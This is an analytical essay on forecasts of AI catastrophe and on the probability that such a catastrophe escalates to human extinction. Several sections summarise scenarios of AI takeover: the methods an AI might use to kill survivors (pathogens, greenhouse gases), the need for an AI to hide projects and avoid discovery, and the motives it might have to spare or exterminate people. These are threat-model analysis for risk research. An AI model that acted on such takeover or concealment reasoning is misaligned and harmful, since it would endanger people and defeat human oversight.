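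*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* uses this kind of extrapolation to look for historical base rates for the risk from superhuman AI. One estimate extends a power law for biological attacks to eight billion deaths. Such attacks are among a group of known extinction threats, none of which has more than a 0.056 percent chance of killing everyone in fifty years. Another estimate fits several distributions to serious incidents involving present AI systems to calculate the chance that one would kill eight billion people. Freitas-Groff calls the fit "tenuous and poor".

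The forecasts don't follow a single curve either. Sandberg and Bostrom published medians for three death tolls, so we can calculate and compare the exponents for each step from one toll to the next. World population was about 6.8 billion in 2008.

| Danger | Exponent from 1 million to 1 billion dead | Exponent from 1 billion dead to extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Single biggest natural pandemic | 0.4 | 2.4 |
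| All nuclear wars | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Superintelligent AI | 0.1 | 0 |

A power law would give the same exponent in both columns. At the highest death tolls, the curve becomes flat for AI but about six times as steep for pandemics and nuclear wars, as one would expect if the last survivors are the hardest to kill.

No disaster can kill more people than exist, so world population also limits the curve. One way to apply this limit is to count a disaster as extinction whenever the power law gives it a death toll above the world's population. With an exponent of 0.27, 55 percent of catastrophes would then kill at least 95 percent of people, and 54 percent would kill everyone. Almost none would kill at least 95 percent but leave survivors. This conflicts with the answers of Metaculus users, who think that a population of 400 million would survive more often than not.

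The alternative is to cut the curve off at 100 percent and rescale the rest. The escalation probability becomes

(0.95^(−a) − 1) / (0.10^(−a) − 1),

which is never higher than about 2.2 percent for any positive exponent. This could produce the 2 percent for nuclear war in Besiroglu's table, but it could not produce 30 percent for AI, let alone 68. Those answers make sense only if forecasters place a separate lump of probability at the top of the scale, for a type of disaster that kills nearly everyone when it happens at all.

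### Two kinds of AI catastrophe

The main accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe may explain that lump of probability. ÓhÉigeartaigh lists three routes. People could use AI to fight more destructive wars, or AI could speed up dangerous research, for example in biology, beyond what governments can control. The third route is losing control of an AI system that plans better than any human, which researchers connect most directly with extinction. The first two routes mostly lead to wars and pandemics, which forecasters give a low probability of escalating to extinction.

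Suppose, then, that every AI catastrophe is either a takeover or a case of accident or misuse. Let s be the share that are takeovers, T the chance that a takeover catastrophe reduces the population by 95 percent, and M the same chance for accidents and misuse. The overall escalation probability is

s × T + (1 − s) × M.

If T is 90 percent and M is 3 percent, takeovers must make up 75 percent of AI catastrophes to produce the October 2024 figure of 68 percent, but only 31 percent to produce the June 2026 figure of 30 percent. These values of T and M are illustrative, and the Ragnarök series has no questions about either. Other plausible values change the shares, but the drop is still large.

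| Assumed T | Assumed M | Takeover share, October 2024 | Takeover share, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 75% | 31% |
| 90% | 10% | 73% | 25% |
| 75% | 3% | 90% | 38% |

In October 2024, the Ragnarök answers implied an 11.1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe. By June 2026, they implied 8.8 percent. Under the first row's assumptions, the shares imply that the chance of a takeover catastrophe fell from 8.3 to 2.7 percent over that period, while the chance of a catastrophe through accident or misuse rose from 2.8 to 6 percent.

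Forecasters could also have kept the takeover share at 75 percent and become more optimistic about what a takeover would do to people, in which case T would have had to fall from 90 to 39 percent. The answers on Metaculus are consistent with both explanations. Either could result from a change in who was forecasting, because Metaculus gives most of the weight to a few dozen recent forecasts.

In the tournament, the superforecasters' implied escalation probability was far lower for 2030 than for 2100. The two-kinds model also fits this difference if they thought AI would still be too weak for a takeover in 2030.

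Researchers who have estimated the death toll of a takeover disagree about whether T is close to 90 percent. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt puts the chance that a takeover leads to extinction at around 25 percent and expects about half of all people to die on average. If a takeover doesn't lead to extinction, Greenblatt expects about 35 percent of people to die on average, which allows for many disasters that kill billions but not everyone. These figures include takeovers that kill hardly anyone, so the chance of extinction must be higher than 25 percent among takeovers that kill at least a tenth of humanity.

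John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, expects either few deaths or nearly total ones:

- a 63 percent chance that superintelligence kills less than 1 percent of people
- an 8 percent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 percent
- a 29 percent chance of extinction, or of a tiny remnant that the AI keeps in zoo-like conditions.

Dividing 29 by 37 gives a 78 percent chance that a disaster that has killed 1 percent of people will go on to kill nearly everyone. For a disaster that has killed 10 percent, the chance would be at least as high. This estimate is much higher than most in the table of forecasts, but it is about superintelligence and so largely excludes misuse of weaker systems.

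### Whether an AI that killed a tenth of humanity would finish

The argument for a high escalation probability is that an AI which had deliberately killed 830 million people would already have found a method that works and overcome whatever resistance it met. Levin adds that human defences tend to fail suddenly. An army can largely protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses, and hospitals keep deaths in a pandemic low until they are full. If armies, hospitals, power grids and factories all failed, the survivors would be much easier to kill than the first victims.

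Levin also thinks that few combinations of an AI's abilities and aims would lead it to kill about half of humanity, and compares this with plane crashes. Of crashes that kill anyone, roughly half kill everyone on board and only a few kill something like a third or a half, because few combinations of speed and angle would do so. A superintelligence strong enough to win could probably kill humanity many times over.

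This argument applies to takeovers. An accident or a terrorist attack could kill a tenth of humanity even if no person or machine were able to kill the rest. The spread of a pathogen designed with an AI system's help would depend on its biology and on how people responded. Even in a takeover, an AI able to kill everyone might fail or have no motive to try. The main objections to the argument concern remote survivors, the human response and the AI's motives.

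#### Survivors in remote places

Rodriguez considers it very unlikely that humanity would die out after a catastrophe that killed 90 percent of people, even with ruined infrastructure and a nuclear winter. About 800 million people would remain, and those who survived the famine could live on stored food while they learned to fish and farm in the new climate. Rodriguez still considers extinction fairly unlikely if 99.99 percent of people died, leaving 800,000 survivors.

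Survivors would live in many separate groups, and extinction would require every group to die out. Rodriguez imagines eight million people in 800 groups of 10,000, each with a 99 percent chance of dying out. If their fates were independent, the chance of all 800 dying out would be 0.99 to the power of 800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 and the same odds for each group, it would be 45 percent.

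The calculation assumes that each group's survival is independent of the others', which would not be true if a hostile AI were trying to kill them all. Droughts and outbreaks strike some groups and miss others, but an AI that had found a way to locate and kill one group could use it on the next. Rodriguez's cases are wars, pandemics and impacts that end, after which the survivors face nature and one another, so they are good evidence about AI accidents and misuse but much weaker evidence about AI takeovers.

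Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined whether an AI could succeed if it did try to kill everyone. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer reports the results for three methods:

- **Nuclear weapons** would probably fail. The world has just over 12,000 warheads, too few to target everyone or to contaminate all farmland.
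- **Pathogens** could come close. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000, but a combination of diseases might kill nearly everyone it reached. The AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves.
- **Greenhouse gases** far stronger than carbon dioxide could make the whole planet uninhabitable. A few hundred million tonnes would be enough, less than the mass of plastic that people produce each year.

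Only the greenhouse gases would reach remote survivors without the AI having to search for them. Making enough of the gases would take large factories and time, so the AI would have to hide the project or already control the industry.

Vermeer concludes that an AI would need four things to cause extinction: the goal of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to get human help and avoid discovery, and the ability to keep running without people. The last matters most for whether a catastrophe becomes extinction, because the AI would still have to act after society began to collapse. If it depended on human engineers to run its power stations, it would endanger itself by killing them.

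The Existential Risk Observatory replied that an AI already in control could take as long as it liked to kill the survivors. It could also order some people to kill others, or to build weapons under a false pretext. This is a good answer to the claim that remote people are too hard to reach, provided that the AI's control is permanent.

The forecasts might also leave out a slow extinction, because it could end after their deadline. Hadshar reports that in the survey after the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction, given general AI by 2070, rose from 1 percent by 2100 to 3 percent by 2200. The experts' median rose only from 6 to 7 percent. Part of the superforecasters' increase must come from new disasters after 2100, but some may come from earlier disasters whose survivors die out after 2100.

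#### The human response

People would react to a disaster that had killed hundreds of millions. They could shut down data centres, isolate themselves or attack whatever they thought was responsible. AI systems might help them. Some tournament teams argued that AI could improve security as well as weaken it. One of ÓhÉigeartaigh's conditions for extinction is that humanity fails to learn about the threat and respond to it in time.

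Levin uses human resistance to support the opposite conclusion. If people saw an AI's factories ruining the planet, they would fight. They might win early, which would keep the death toll low. If they couldn't win, the AI would have a reason to exterminate them, because survivors might attack again. Levin sees few stable outcomes in which an AI kills billions and then lets the rest live.

This argument seems too confident about the last step, from catastrophe to extinction. An AI would need to destroy armies, governments and laboratories to be safe, but a few million farmers without electricity would threaten it very little, so preventing resistance would give it little reason to kill them.

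#### Motives for sparing people

Greenblatt doubts extinction mainly because an AI that had taken over would give up very little by sparing people. It might expand its industry until it boiled the oceans or used up the biosphere, which would kill everyone unless it acted to keep them alive. Doing so would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach in space. Even a very slight preference for human survival could therefore be enough for it to spare people.

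Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI would have at least this slight motive to spare people at perhaps 85 percent. It might care a little about people because of its training, or expect another powerful being, such as an alien civilisation, to reward it for sparing them. The motive could still be too weak to save people, for example if the AI were impatient or competing with other AIs that would not slow down. One commenter accepted the form of the argument but put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent, which would mean that most takeovers lead to extinction.

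Greenblatt's 25 percent chance of extinction combines about 15 points from industrial expansion, about 4 from an AI that actively wanted to kill people or change them beyond recognition, and about 5 from killing during the takeover itself. If the AI had a slight motive to spare people, that would protect them only from industrial expansion, because an AI that expected mass killing to help it win would have a much stronger reason to kill.

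Greenblatt's 25 percent is probably too low for a takeover that has already killed a tenth of humanity, because those deaths would be evidence that the AI cared little about people or found killing useful. But an AI might kill a billion people to gain power and have no reason to kill more once it was secure.

Freitas-Groff looks at what humans have done to other species. Humans use or have modified much of the Earth's land, but most species have survived them. Estimates of the share of species that die out when a far more intelligent one appears range from 0 to 67 percent, with a weighted average of 6.7 percent. Large animals fared much worse than the average, and many disappeared soon after people arrived. Averaged together, all the historical comparisons imply that superhuman AI would come to control 16 to 26 percent of human resources, and that the chance of human extinction by 2070 is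 0.03 to 4 percent. They suggest that humans are considerably more likely to lose control than to die out, although humans never had superhuman abilities or a reason to fear most of the species they spared.

### When a lower escalation probability does not mean less danger

A forecaster who starts to expect more survivable disasters will raise the chance of a catastrophe but lower the chance that a catastrophe escalates to extinction. Suppose someone expects a 4 percent chance of a takeover catastrophe and then learns that AI has made it much easier to design pathogens. The example again uses illustrative escalation probabilities of 90 percent for takeovers and 3 percent for accidents and misuse.

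| | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover catastrophe | 4% | 4% |
| Catastrophe through accident or misuse | 1% | 9% |
| Any AI catastrophe | 5% | 13% |
| Near extinction through AI | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| Escalation probability | 73% | 30% |

The escalation probability falls by more than half, even though near extinction has become slightly more likely and the forecaster is no less worried about takeovers than before.

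The implied risk of near extinction on Metaculus fell from 7.5 percent in October 2024. With a 30 percent chance that an AI catastrophe would escalate to near extinction, the risk would have stayed at 7.5 percent only if the chance of an AI catastrophe had risen from 11 to 25 percent. That chance fell to about 9 percent instead.

The choice of lower threshold has a similar effect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median chance of an AI catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by then was 1 percent if AI progresses slowly and 5 percent if it progresses rapidly. Dividing these figures by 62 percent gives an escalation probability of roughly 2 to 8 percent, although the 62 percent was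 not conditional on either pace of progress. The escalation probability is low because the experts expect small disasters to be common.

Some forecasters in the 2026 survey expected warning events to bring protective rules before any AI disaster killed a tenth of humanity. If they are right, a survivable disaster could make extinction less likely. The 6 percent from McCaslin and colleagues applies only if the response to an earlier disaster was ineffective.
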